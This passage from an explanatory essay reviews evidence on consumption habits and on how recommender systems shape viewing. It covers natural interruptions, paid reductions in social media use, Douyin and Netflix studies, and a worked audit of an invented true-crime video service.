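They tried the idea first on simulated customers with a known habit strength of 0.6. When upgrades were available on three-quarters of occasions, the estimate was 0.61. When they were available on only a quarter, it rose to 1.25 because the estimate still included the effect of lasting tastes. Price discounts gave worse estimates, roughly 1.5 to 1.8, however often they occurred. Removing a product from sale gave estimates between 1.1 and 1.4, about twice the true value.

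The real data covered close to 90,000 rentals by repeat customers of one international car rental company in 2011 and 2012. Customers received upgrades in 48% of rentals, and in 78% of those where they had reserved a subcompact. Sudhir and Yang found that the last car driven affected the next reservation. The effect looked larger when they left out customers who had received upgrades, which suggests that ordinary records overstate it.

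This is evidence for carry-over, but the upgrades were not random. Business customers, frequent renters and members of the higher loyalty tiers received more of them. The company did not share its inventory, so the researchers inferred shortages from how many cars left and came back within the hour. After they accounted for the differences between customers, upgrades were still more likely when cars were scarce. They also assumed that nobody books a small car hoping to get a larger one. Customers who had learned to do that would keep reserving subcompacts after an upgrade, so the estimate of carry-over would be too low.

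The carry-over may not be habit, either. Someone who drives a midsize car for four days, the typical length of a rental, may reserve one next time because they learned that they prefer it.

A beer shortage in Chile lasted longer and also affected purchases after it ended. *Estudio empírico de un shock de oferta transitorio en la lealtad* (2016), a thesis on the episode, traces the shortage to the country's 2010 earthquake. According to Levine and Seiler's description of research by Figueroa, Musalem and Noton, the earthquake damaged two leading brands' factories and kept their beer out of shops for several weeks. When the beer came back, the two brands had a smaller market share than before, and smaller brands had a larger one. Figueroa and colleagues interpret this as a change in how much people valued the brands.

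That interpretation is reasonable because the shortage lasted long enough for drinkers to buy a substitute repeatedly, not just once. But the earthquake disrupted more than the beer supply. According to *Prices and Supply Disruptions during Natural Disasters*, the number of goods on sale in Chilean supermarkets fell by 32%, reached its lowest point 61 days after the earthquake, and was still well below normal after six months. The smaller brewers may have kept some of the shelf space they gained, and drinkers may have discovered beers they would always have preferred. An auditor would want to check whether the same households kept buying the substitutes in shops where the old brands were fully back in stock.

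### Paying people to use social media less

Researchers can pay people to change their behaviour instead of waiting for a disaster to disrupt it. Allcott and colleagues ran such an experiment from March to July 2020. About 2,000 American adults installed software that recorded which app was open on their phones every five seconds while the screen was on. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day. The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

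While the payments lasted, these participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group, a reduction of 39%. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. They did not make up the time with other apps on their phones, and they reported using social media less on other devices too.

The method from the invented licensing dispute can be used to estimate roughly how strong habit is in these figures. The 19 minutes are 34% of the original reduction, so b is about 0.34 for a three-week period. The shortfall then shrank to 63% of its previous size, which implies that about 71% of the habit stock fades every three weeks. With those values, habit would nearly double the long-run effect of any permanent push towards more or less use.

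The same experiment tested self-control. Randomly chosen participants could set a daily time limit for an app, which blocked the app once they reached it. They weren't paid to set limits, but they cut their use by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and 78% still had limits tight enough to matter in the final weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People who want to limit themselves this way probably expect to use the apps more than they would like.

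Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The 31% refers to how much less people would use the apps if they had no trouble controlling themselves, not to the share of use that habit causes. The figure comes from a model, and no group in the experiment cut its use by that much over the long run. In the main version of the model, they assume that the time limits remove self-control problems completely, and they treat the 22 minutes as the direct effect of those problems. The model then adds the further use that results from the habit this extra use creates. The result depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how habits fade, although most of the alternatives they tried gave larger effects.

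Participants varied widely around the average. In their later policy brief, Allcott and colleagues report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They note that short-video feeds have spread widely since 2020, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Random assignment makes the persistence hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish the cause. Three weeks of lower use may have weakened a craving. Participants may also have deleted an app or turned off its notifications and never changed the settings back, or found that they enjoyed their evenings more without it. The recommenders also had three weeks of unusual behaviour to learn from. The experiment measured minutes of use, so it provides little evidence about whether people came to want different content.

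Whether a study detects carry-over can depend on what it measures. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) tested two changes to Facebook and then removed them. One group saw reminders of what they meant to do on the site. Their median daily visits fell from 29.4 before the reminders to 9.8 after the reminders stopped, and some described a new habit of asking themselves why they were opening Facebook. Another group used Facebook without its news feed. After the feed returned, they reported less passive browsing of it than before. The lasting change in that group was in how people used the site, which a count of minutes or visits could easily miss.

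### Four weeks without Douyin, or without its algorithm

*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* summarises an experiment that tested the effect of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, separately from the effect of its personalised recommendations. For four weeks, researchers paid one group to stop using Douyin and another to use it without personalisation. Afterwards, the people who had given up the app did not significantly change how much they used it, but those who had gone without personalisation used it significantly less than the comparison group. They also reported working or studying more efficiently and had a more negative view of Douyin.

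If habit alone explained the results, people who stopped using an app would have shown more carry-over, not less, than people who continued with a duller feed, because stopping means going without more of the app. Based on the habit estimated from the American experiment, people who gave up an app for four weeks should have come back using it about a third less.

People who watched non-personalised videos for a month may have learned how much of the app's appeal came from personalisation, because they opened it as usual and found it less rewarding. Their lower opinion of Douyin is consistent with this. People who stopped using the app had no such disappointing experience and may have looked forward to coming back.

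The experiment may also have been too small to detect the habit. Gao (2022), in *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*, registered a plan for about 75 people in each group. Time spent on an app varies so much between people that groups of this size could miss a one-third drop. The summary gives no effect sizes, so readers cannot tell whether the people who abstained returned to their old level or whether the measurement was too imprecise to show a difference. One group differs significantly from the comparison group and the other doesn't, but this is weak evidence that the two differ from each other, and the summary reports no direct test between them.

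Participants turned personalisation off by logging out and watching as guests, which could also affect the measurements. If some of them got used to this and stayed logged out, their account records would show lower use even if they watched as much as before. Screen-time records from their phones would not have this problem, and the researchers collected both kinds of record.

Gao (2025) registered a larger version with 750 people in *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, which began in December 2024. The analysis plan in *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, by Gao, Gao and colleagues, includes four more weeks of monitoring after the restrictions end and a question on whether Douyin's recommendations became less engaging after the first month. The answers could help show whether people use the app less because they want it less or because its recommendations have become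 worse.

### Series that run out and news that people had avoided

These experiments changed how long people spent on an app, but an audit of true-crime viewing needs evidence of how people choose among programmes within a service. The natural interruption there is the end of a series, because viewers who have seen the last available episode must pick something else or stop watching. Zeller (2023), in *Drip or drop*, used automatically recorded viewing data to study how episode timing affects television streaming. He found state dependence within and across shows, so watching one show can make a person more likely to watch another, although the effect across shows was incomplete.

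On the invented service, a user who finishes one true-crime series and starts another might therefore be carrying a habit over. However, running out of episodes is a less random interruption than a hurricane, because the viewers who finish first are usually those who like the show most, and the service decides when to release more episodes. Zeller considered an experiment on release dates impractical because viewers talk to each other about what they watch. He instead used a structural model of viewing, which relies on many of the assumptions that interruption designs try to avoid.

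A temporary intervention can also increase consumption. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave Chinese university students free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive news. When the researchers also encouraged some students to read it for a limited time, those students kept reading after the encouragement stopped. They may have formed a habit, or they may have discovered that the news was worth reading, which they could not easily judge beforehand. Similarly, a recommender that promotes an unfamiliar genre for a few weeks could lead a user to keep consuming it without changing the user's underlying preferences.

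### Length, type of good and measure

Whether an interruption is long enough to test for habit depends on how fast the habit fades. At the slow rate Keane found for ketchup, a household that had to buy another brand once would lose only 9% of its built-up preference for its usual brand, and after eight such purchases it would lose a little over half. Even a precise test after one disrupted purchase can therefore miss most of a slow habit. Slow fading would also help explain why several weeks without two leading beers changed the Chilean market, while a single disrupted purchase had no detectable effect on American water buyers.

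The length of the interruption cannot explain everything, because four weeks away from Douyin had no detectable effect and three weeks of reduced social media use did. The type of good probably matters as well. Brands of still water taste much alike, so trying a new one gives people little reason to change. People can learn more from trying a larger car or an unfamiliar kind of news because it differs more from what they are used to. Social media use also depends on routines, such as checking a phone on waking, which a few weeks of doing something else can disrupt. Watching true crime on a video service shares features with all these cases, so an auditor should not use a habit estimate from another product.

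The studies also measure different kinds of persistence. The hurricane study measures which brand people choose when they buy water, while the social media experiment measures how much time people spend, whatever they see. After an interruption, someone could use a video service on as many evenings as before but watch less true crime, or could watch less of everything in the same proportions. An auditor of the invented service would need to track both the number of evenings and the share spent on true crime for long enough to see whether any difference fades.

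These explanations are tentative because there are so few studies. The interruptions differ in length, product, country and method, and no experiment has varied only the length. This would be fairly easy on a video service. The auditor could make a genre unavailable to randomly chosen users for one, four or twelve weeks, then compare what the groups watched once it came back.

### Why carry-over says nothing about intent

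A rental company might upgrade a customer because it has run out of subcompacts, or because it hopes the customer will get used to a bigger car. The customer drives the same car either way, so any carry-over to later choices will be the same. Sudhir and Yang used their estimates to simulate free upgrades to more profitable cars and found that they would raise later revenue, because some customers would go on to reserve the better class. A company could exploit this effect, but the estimate would be the same even if the company had never thought of doing so.

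An interruption gives a clean measure of habit only when its cause is unrelated to the supplier's plans for the customer. Hurricanes and licensing disputes meet that condition, so they necessarily contain no information about those plans. On the invented service, the month without true crime would give the same b and d whatever had caused the earlier rise in viewing.

The Douyin experiment comes closer to testing the supplier's choices, because it switched off personalisation and left the rest of the app in place. If later use also falls in the larger trial, that will be evidence that personalised recommendations have a lasting effect on how much people watch. Engineers could have built a system with that effect whether they wanted only to match videos to existing tastes or wanted people to come back more often.

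## Separating the effect of a recommendation from the user's own taste

The Douyin experiment tested a whole feed with and without personalisation. An auditor of the invented video service would also want to know how much true crime people watched because the service recommended it, but an estimate from the service's ordinary records would be far too high. Suppose the service puts a row of true crime at the top of the home screen for 90% of fans and 10% of everyone else, and the row has no effect on what anyone watches. As before, one user in five is a fan who picks true crime on 42% of evenings, and the others pick it on 2%. Users who get the row then watch true crime on about 30% of evenings, and users who don't get it watch on about 3%, only because fans are much more likely to get the row.

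### People who would have watched anyway

The effect of a recommendation becomes harder to separate from the user's own taste as the recommender gets better at predicting that taste. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens at Spotify. A listener who checks a favourite artist's new releases every week will play the new album with or without a recommendation. A model that predicts who will press play after a recommendation favours such listeners because they are the easiest to predict. A model trained only on recommendations that the service actually made cannot separate the listener's liking for the music from the effect of recommending it.

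Spotify has the data to separate a recommendation's effect from the listener's own taste because it withholds a small share of recommendations at random (a "holdback"). Vlontzos and colleagues trained a model on records of both shown and withheld recommendations, then stopped recommending items to listeners who would probably find them unprompted. In a test on millions of users, this cut the number of recommendations by 7%. Listening to the recommended content fell by 0.37%, which is within the margin of error. The researchers go too far when they infer that the other 93% of recommendations led people to things they would not have found. The 7% depends partly on the cut-off they chose, and a stricter one might have removed more recommendations with little loss of listening.

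*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) used sudden shocks to the traffic of individual Amazon products and concluded that recommendations caused only about a quarter of the clicks they received, which is very different from the earlier figure. For the other clicks, shoppers would have reached the product anyway and used the link because it was convenient. The share evidently depends on the service and on what the researcher counts, so an auditor can't rely on a figure from elsewhere.

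Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help separate a recommendation's effect from the user's own taste. A recommender's logs contain only the user-item pairs that it showed, as *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) points out. Developers then retrain the recommender on those logs. As a result, the behaviour that is supposed to reveal users' tastes already reflects earlier recommendations, a problem that *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) calls algorithmic confounding.

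### The Netflix choice model

The most detailed attempt to separate taste from recommendation on a video service is Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues' *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026), which uses viewing records from Netflix. In their model, a user i picks one title or watches nothing on each day t, and the value of title j to that user is:

U(i,j,t) = A(i,t)·B(j) + Σ β(j,r)R(i,j,r,t) + ε(i,j,t)

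- B(j) is a list of numbers describing the title. The model learns these numbers from what people watch, without using labels such as genre or cast. It places *Love Is Blind* close to other dating shows and far from action films.
- A(i,t) is a matching list of the user's preferences on that day. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the user's liking for the title.
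- β(j,r) is the recommendation bonus, the extra value that a title gains from appearing in part r of the home screen. R is 1 if the title appears there and 0 if it doesn't. The parts are the large banner, the top 25 titles and the top 100, and the model adds up the bonuses that apply.
- ε(i,j,t) is the random remainder, as in the standard choice model.

Learning a separate list of preferences for each of millions of people would take too much computing, so the model calculates A from the user's viewing history. It looks up the numbers for every title the user watched before day t, transforms them, weights each title and adds the results. Two users with the same history will therefore have different preferences in the model after one finishes three true-crime series and the other watches three comedies.

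Zielnicki and colleagues fitted the model to 35 days of data from February and March 2025, covering about 2 million American users who could choose from roughly 7,000 titles. When someone watched several titles in a day, the researchers picked one at random.

An item that usually appears beside weak alternatives will attract more clicks than an equally good item with strong competition. Research reviewed in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) found that choice models also reduce this bias, because they compare each item with the other options the user had.

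### Leftover variation in what users see

The equation alone does not solve the problem of targeting, so the researchers need to compare similar users who saw different recommendations to estimate the bonus. They control for the characteristics that the recommender could observe and treat any remaining differences in exposure as random. They attribute these differences to exploration, in which the recommender shows some titles partly at random to learn how people respond. If users have the same history but only some are recommended a certain documentary, a difference between the two groups in how often they watch it should reflect the recommendation.

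This works only if the analyst's model includes everything the recommender used. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows that this condition easily fails, even inside the company that owns the data. In the paper's simulation, a recommender used an extra piece of information about users for one day. Engineers then trained a simpler version on that day's records without that information. The simpler version misjudged which items worked and got fewer clicks, although the same training method had worked well before. It recovered a day later, once its training records came from a recommender that also ignored the information.

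The Netflix equation calculates preferences from viewing history alone. If the recommender also used ratings, it would recommend more true crime to someone who had rated it highly than to someone with the same viewing history who hadn't. The first person would also be keener to watch it, so the model's estimate of the recommendation's effect would include some of the effect of that person's taste.

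Zielnicki and colleagues checked this in two ways. They re-estimated the bonuses using records from a randomised experiment and got similar results. They also used the experiment to test the model's predictions. The experiment ran for five weeks, with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, the researchers promoted one category of titles, such as films or unscripted shows, and removed a random selection of other titles from the recommendations to make room.

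For each of the eight groups of users, the researchers measured where the demoted titles' lost plays went. If those titles lost 100 plays and a comedy gained 5, the comedy's diversion ratio is 5%. Some lost plays went to no title because people watched nothing. The researchers then fitted the model to users outside the eight groups, simulated the same changes to the home screen, and compared the predicted ratios with the measured ones. The correlation was 0.86.

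The test is good evidence that the model predicts how viewing moves between titles when the home screen changes. But it covers only what people chose while the changes were in place, so it doesn't show how tastes develop.

### What better recommendations add

The researchers estimated the bonus and the preferences separately, so they could simulate other recommenders. They measured engagement as the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to matrix factorisation, the kind of method it used about ten years earlier. It would fall by 12% if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 16% if the recommendations were random. The first two alternatives would also concentrate viewing on far fewer titles.

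These figures have errors in both directions. The simulated matrix factorisation was a basic, untuned version, so Netflix's real system of 2015 may have done better. On the other hand, the simulations keep the recommendation bonus at its present size, but people would probably stop trusting a home screen full of random titles, so Zielnicki and colleagues think the true losses would be larger.

The 4% doesn't look too high in light of a later experiment. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared Netflix subscribers whose recommender stayed frozen for 60 days with subscribers who received every update, 8.56 million people in all. The updates raised the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%, which is about a twentieth of the gain that the model estimates for ten years of progress, in a sixtieth of the time.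 This comparison assumes steady gains, though, and there is no reason to expect them.

The same paper reports that about 80% of Netflix viewing hours come from recommendations, but this figure doesn't measure how much viewing the recommendations cause. In the simulations, people with random recommendations still watched something on 84% as many days as before. Hours and days are different measures, and random recommendations still have some effect, but most of this viewing would apparently have happened with much worse recommendations.

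### Selection, exposure and targeting

The Netflix study also asks why people watch the titles that the recommender picks for them. For each title it compares the chance that someone who gets the recommendation watches the title with the chance that an average user would watch it without a recommendation. The gap between them has three parts:

- **Selection** accounts for 51.3% of the gap. People who get the recommendation would be more likely than average to watch the title even without it.
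- **Exposure** accounts for 6.8%. This is how much a recommendation would raise the chance for an average user. (Elsewhere, exposure simply means seeing an item.)
- **Targeting** accounts for 41.9%. A recommendation raises the chance by more among the people who get it than it would among average users.

The exposure part is small only compared with the other parts. Recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they watch it, but that chance is tiny without the recommendation.

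The model gives each title the same bonus for every user, so the targeting part can't show that Netflix finds people who are easy to influence. Suppose that on the invented service a recommendation triples the odds of watching a certain series. An average user's chance then rises from 2% to 5.8%, and a fan's rises from 25% to 50%. Of the 48-point gap between the fan with the recommendation and the average user without it, selection accounts for 23 points (48%), exposure for 3.8 (8%) and targeting for 21.2 (44%). These shares are close to the Netflix figures, although the fan is no more suggestible than anyone else. The same bonus adds more percentage points when the starting chance is 25% than when it is 2%.

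### Why the bonus is not a measure of engineered taste

None of these parts measures a change in taste. If engineered change were present in the Netflix data, much of it would be in the selection part, which looks like the user's own taste. For example, someone on the invented service might start the year with little interest in true crime and watch a lot of it after six months of heavy promotion. A researcher who fitted the Netflix model in July would estimate a strong preference for true crime from that history. The model would then predict that most of the person's viewing would have happened without a recommendation. That would be correct for July, but the preference might exist only because of what the service showed between January and June.

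The model cannot distinguish that person from a lifelong fan with the same history. Zielnicki and colleagues say they wanted to model how preferences evolve and were less interested in separating habit from lasting differences between people. This suits their purpose, because a model can predict tonight's viewing accurately without identifying where the preference came from. An audit, however, has to identify that origin.

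The uniform bonus is a limitation here too. If recommendations strongly influenced a small group of users and hardly affected the rest, the model would produce one moderate estimate for everybody. Thirty-five days is also short compared with the six months over which true-crime viewing grew on the invented service.

### Learning from a recommendation

A recommendation may make people aware of a title or persuade them that they will enjoy it, and the Netflix bonus combines the two effects. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) separated them in an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't stream them. People use the site to choose a film and return to rate it after watching.

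The researchers took the 750 unseen films that the website predicted each user would like best and ranked them by predicted rating. They then went down the list three films at a time and randomly put one of each three into each of these groups:

- control films, which the experiment neither recommended nor asked about;
- survey films, which users saw only as a title and poster in a survey about how much they expected to like them;
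- recommended films, which could appear among the user's "top picks" with a predicted rating, and some of which were also in the survey.

This design removes the bias that targeting would cause, because the website predicted that the user would like all three films about equally. Any difference in how often people watched them must come from the experiment or from chance.

The main analysis followed 1,006 users for up to about six months. In sets of three films where at least one had appeared in the survey or the recommendations, people watched 1.2% of the control films. The rate was 0.2 percentage points higher for films in the survey group, and a further 1.8 points higher for films in the recommended group. The relative size of these two effects depends on what counts as a viewing. When every new rating counted, without a check on when the person had seen the film, the survey added 1.1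 points and the recommendation a further 1.3. On either count, recommending a film increased viewing by more than just reminding people that it exists.

Users' own estimates suggest that part of the extra effect came from giving them information. They were more likely to watch films that they expected to like and felt sure about. On average, a recommendation did not make them surer or bring their expected rating closer to the website's prediction. For films they had been very uncertain about, it did both slightly, moving their expected rating about 0.05 points closer on a five-point scale. The true effect may be larger, because the researchers could measure it only for films that people had not yet watched, which leaves out those that a recommendation had persuaded them to see. Recommendations also raised the chance that someone opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from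 1.2%.

Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) conclude in a more recent version, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, that information matters more than awareness, particularly for less experienced consumers.

The extra viewing on MovieLens may therefore come from users discovering films that suit their existing tastes. The researchers assumed that each user has a fixed but partly unknown liking for every film, so the experiment does not prove that tastes stayed the same. But it shows that an auditor who finds an effect of recommendations needs further evidence before calling it a change in taste.

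Trying one title may also help users discover whether they like similar ones. MovieLens users were more certain about films that resembled ones they had already seen, so someone on the invented service who tries one true-crime series may find it easier to judge the next.

### A randomised boost as an instrument

Random recommendations can also help measure how past viewing affects later viewing. People are more likely to watch what the recommender shows them, so randomly varying what it shows creates random variation in their viewing histories, as Zielnicki and colleagues mention in passing. Economists call such a source of variation an instrument, and the exclusion restriction applies to it as it does to an interruption.

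On the invented service, the auditor could choose users at random and promote true crime on their home screens for two weeks. Suppose they watch it on 16% of evenings during the boost, while a comparison group stays at 10%. The service then removes the boost. Four weeks later, the boosted group watches true crime on 11.5% of evenings and the comparison group is still at 10%. The carry-over is the difference that remains divided by the difference during the boost:

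(11.5 − 10) / (16 − 10) = 1.5 / 6 = 0.25

A quarter of the extra viewing remains after four weeks. The auditor has to compare the groups as randomly assigned, including the boosted users who ignored the promotion. Comparing the people who watched more true crime with those who didn't would let existing fans bias the result again.

The result describes people whose viewing changed because of the boost. Fans who would have watched just as much anyway and people who never responded do not contribute to it. The result is also measured at a single date, so it cannot give both the strength of a habit and the rate at which it fades, and it is not the same quantity as the b of 0.25 in the earlier examples.

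Such a test needs a lot of users. If the share of evenings spent on true crime has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across users, the 95% interval for the carry-over would be roughly 0.16 to 0.34 with 10,000 users in each group. With 1,000 in each group, the interval would include zero.

Even a precise estimate could be wrong if the boost affected later viewing other than through what users watched during the promotion. For example, users might have noticed titles during the promotion and watched them only a month later. An auditor could reduce this problem by leaving out the promoted titles when measuring later viewing. Surveys like those on MovieLens would help to identify users who discovered something about their own taste. This probably happened if the increase lasted mainly among people who had been unsure at the start whether they would like true crime.

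The most doubtful assumption is that the boost did not affect what the recommender showed later. If it did, some or all of the remaining 1.5 points could come from what these users saw on their home screens afterwards rather than from any change in the users.

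## Whether persistence lies in the user or in the recommender

Four weeks after the boost ended on the invented service, the users who had received it still watched true crime on 11.5% of evenings, compared with 10% in the comparison group. The 1.5-point difference could have persisted because the users' taste had changed, because of choices they had saved to their accounts, or because of the recommender's profile of them.

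Users take their tastes with them, so these would show up on a rival service or a new account. Saved choices, such as a followed channel or a subscription, stay with the account and keep delivering episodes until the user cancels them, even after interest has faded. The recommender's profile of the user also stays with the account, but users cannot see it, and the company could overwrite it overnight. Of the three, only a change in taste can be habit, though it may instead be discovery.

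### What remained after the bedtime campaign

The bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied provides the most detailed evidence that a change can persist through a user's profile. The platform, one of the largest for short videos in China, had 28 celebrities record clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, urging viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the recommender added a small constant to these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. It stopped doing so for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed very little of what anyone saw.

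The researchers compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the boosted group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Only 18% of the boosted group received a clip, compared with 2% of the comparison group. If the whole late-night increase came from people who received a clip because of the boost, their late-night use rose by 93%, a surprisingly large effect for one short video.

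The table shows how much more the boosted group used the app in later weeks. The figures for the campaign week are slightly lower than those above because they come from weekly rather than daily records.

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 weeks later | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | no clear effect |

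The late-night figures are stronger evidence than the total-use figures, because the 95% interval for total use includes zero in three of the six weeks for which the researchers report a lasting effect.

Luo and colleagues looked at what the recommender offered after the campaign to find out what had lasted. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games was 3.9% larger in the boosted users' feeds than in the comparison group's, and the share of anime was 2.5% larger. Books lost 2.4% of their share and cars 1.8%. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign.

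The researchers then split the number of videos each user watched in a category into the number recommended and the share of those that the user watched. That share rose in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, users should have become keener on celebrity-related categories especially. The researchers think instead that the recommender got better at choosing videos within each category. They also found no change in the time people spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control. This counts against the idea that the campaign made people fonder of the whole platform, although the researchers cannot fully exclude it.

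They conclude that the campaign revealed demand that already existed. In their model, the user's responses change the recommender's estimate like this:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (true interest − old estimate)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the user sees more of the category, because the responses are then more informative. Because updates use resources, the recommender changes its policy only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold. Suppose the invented service's recommender estimates that a user wants true crime on 10% of evenings when the actual figure is 18%, and that the threshold is 2 points. If ordinary viewing has a weight of 0.1, the estimate moves by 0.8 points and the policy stays the same. If a boost raises the weight to 0.5, the estimate moves by 4 points, and the recommender keeps offering more true crime after the boost has ended, even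 though the user's taste has not changed.

The model shows how a profile could produce a lasting change on its own, but it assumes that tastes are fixed, so it cannot show that they stayed the same. The changes in the feed are good evidence that the profiles changed, but the profiles would also have changed if users had acquired new tastes and the recommender had followed them.

Luo and colleagues reject habit as the explanation because they would expect it to repeat old viewing patterns, not rearrange 38 categories of content. But users may have got into the habit of watching at two in the morning, which could explain why the effect on late-night use outlasted the effect on total use. The recommender could also have produced this pattern if it had learned what these users like at night, since its ranking uses the time of day.

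The researchers' explanation fits other results less well than they suggest. After the campaign, celebrity content's share of the feed grew by only 0.6%, less than that of seven other categories, which is odd if the recommender had been showing too little of it. The researchers also expected the largest gains among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are small enough that they could be due to chance. Still, discovery of existing demand remains a plausible explanation for much of the persistence. A direct test would have restored some boosted users' profiles to their state before the campaign and checked whether those users still stayed up late.

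### Followed accounts on X

Saved choices can make a change last even after a user turns the recommender off. In 2023 the social network X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Around three-quarters of the main sample of 4,965 people had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm off as well as on.

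Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative in their views on policy and current events. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off moved the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty or their hostility towards the other party.

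The accounts people followed help explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and people who switched it on followed more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that these people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. A chronological feed doesn't use a profile, so the extra posts must have come from the accounts people followed. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would keep seeing those accounts' posts, which may be why switching it off had so little effect.

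The 60% is a rough estimate because it comes from the few hundred participants who let the researchers record their feeds. The increase was 9.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 15.5.

The comparison between switching on and switching off has a more basic weakness, because the researchers randomised the feed that people used during the experiment but participants had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those who started on the chronological feed were older and more educated, and more of them used X for news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for these kinds of differences. But people who had opted out of the algorithm may differ in ways that the survey did not measure, such as how much control they want over what they see, and may react differently to the same posts. The experiment did not switch the algorithm on for a group of people, switch it off again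 and then measure their views, so the persistence of the political effect is an inference from two different groups.

Political attitudes also differ from tastes for content, since someone can come to distrust a criminal investigation without wanting to read more about it. Following an account is closer to a consumption choice, but it takes only a moment and can keep adding posts to a feed for years. On the invented service, a user who followed a true-crime channel during the boost might watch its new episodes mainly because they appear on the home screen. An auditor could hide new episodes from followed channels for a random half of users and see how much of the extra viewing disappears.

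### Automated accounts on TikTok

Researchers can remove the user's taste from the experiment by using automated accounts. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the TikTok app on simulated phones, with software that watched every video on a chosen topic and skipped everything else within two seconds. When an account started by watching 25 cooking videos from a search, cooking made up 44.5% of the next 200 videos in its feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything.

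The researchers also copied an account by recording the viewing data that the app sent to TikTok and sending the same data from new accounts. In a check with four copies, each received about as much cooking content as the original, although none had played a video. A viewing record was therefore enough to produce a personalised feed, even with no user whose taste could have changed.

They then used copies of a cooking account to test ways of telling TikTok that a user has lost interest. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked each one "Not Interested". The last figure is close to the level for an account with no cooking history.

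The main experiment had five runs each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In every run, the copies showed disinterest for 200 videos, by skipping or by using the button. Some then started watching videos on the topic again while others continued as before. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when an account that had resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its counterpart. This happened in 11 of the 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of the 15 after using the button.

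Because no human taste was involved, the relapse must have come from TikTok's system. An auditor who saw the same pattern in a person's records could easily mistake it for the return of an old craving.

However, the experiment doesn't show that TikTok's profile kept a trace of the earlier interest. Only accounts that had resumed watching relapsed, so the recommender may have learned about the topic from scratch. It would help to compare them with accounts that had no earlier interest and began watching at the same moment. If the old accounts' feeds filled with the topic faster, some trace had remained. Kaplan and colleagues also warn that real people are less consistent than the software in their experiment and may find a new interest to replace the old one, so human users could relapse at quite different rates.

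### Giving both groups the same treatment afterwards

An older method looks for lasting changes in human users by treating two groups differently for a while and then identically. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google used it to study whether people learn to ignore search ads. Suppose one random group sees more ads than another for three months. Any difference in how often they click then mixes the effects of today's ads with those of the past three months. Once both groups see ads chosen in the same way, any remaining difference must come from what they experienced earlier.

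The drawback is that researchers have to wait for the trial to end. To get results sooner, Google added another group that received the new treatment for only one day, and a fresh random group took its place the next day. On any given day, the researchers could then compare people who had received the new treatment for months with people who were seeing it for the first time. Both groups saw the same treatment that day, so only their histories differed.

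In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and colleagues (2015) tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Each time, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. The habit stock produces a curve of the same shape, but so would gradual learning. They attribute the change to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, which sounds more like learning what to expect than like habit. The effects were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half.

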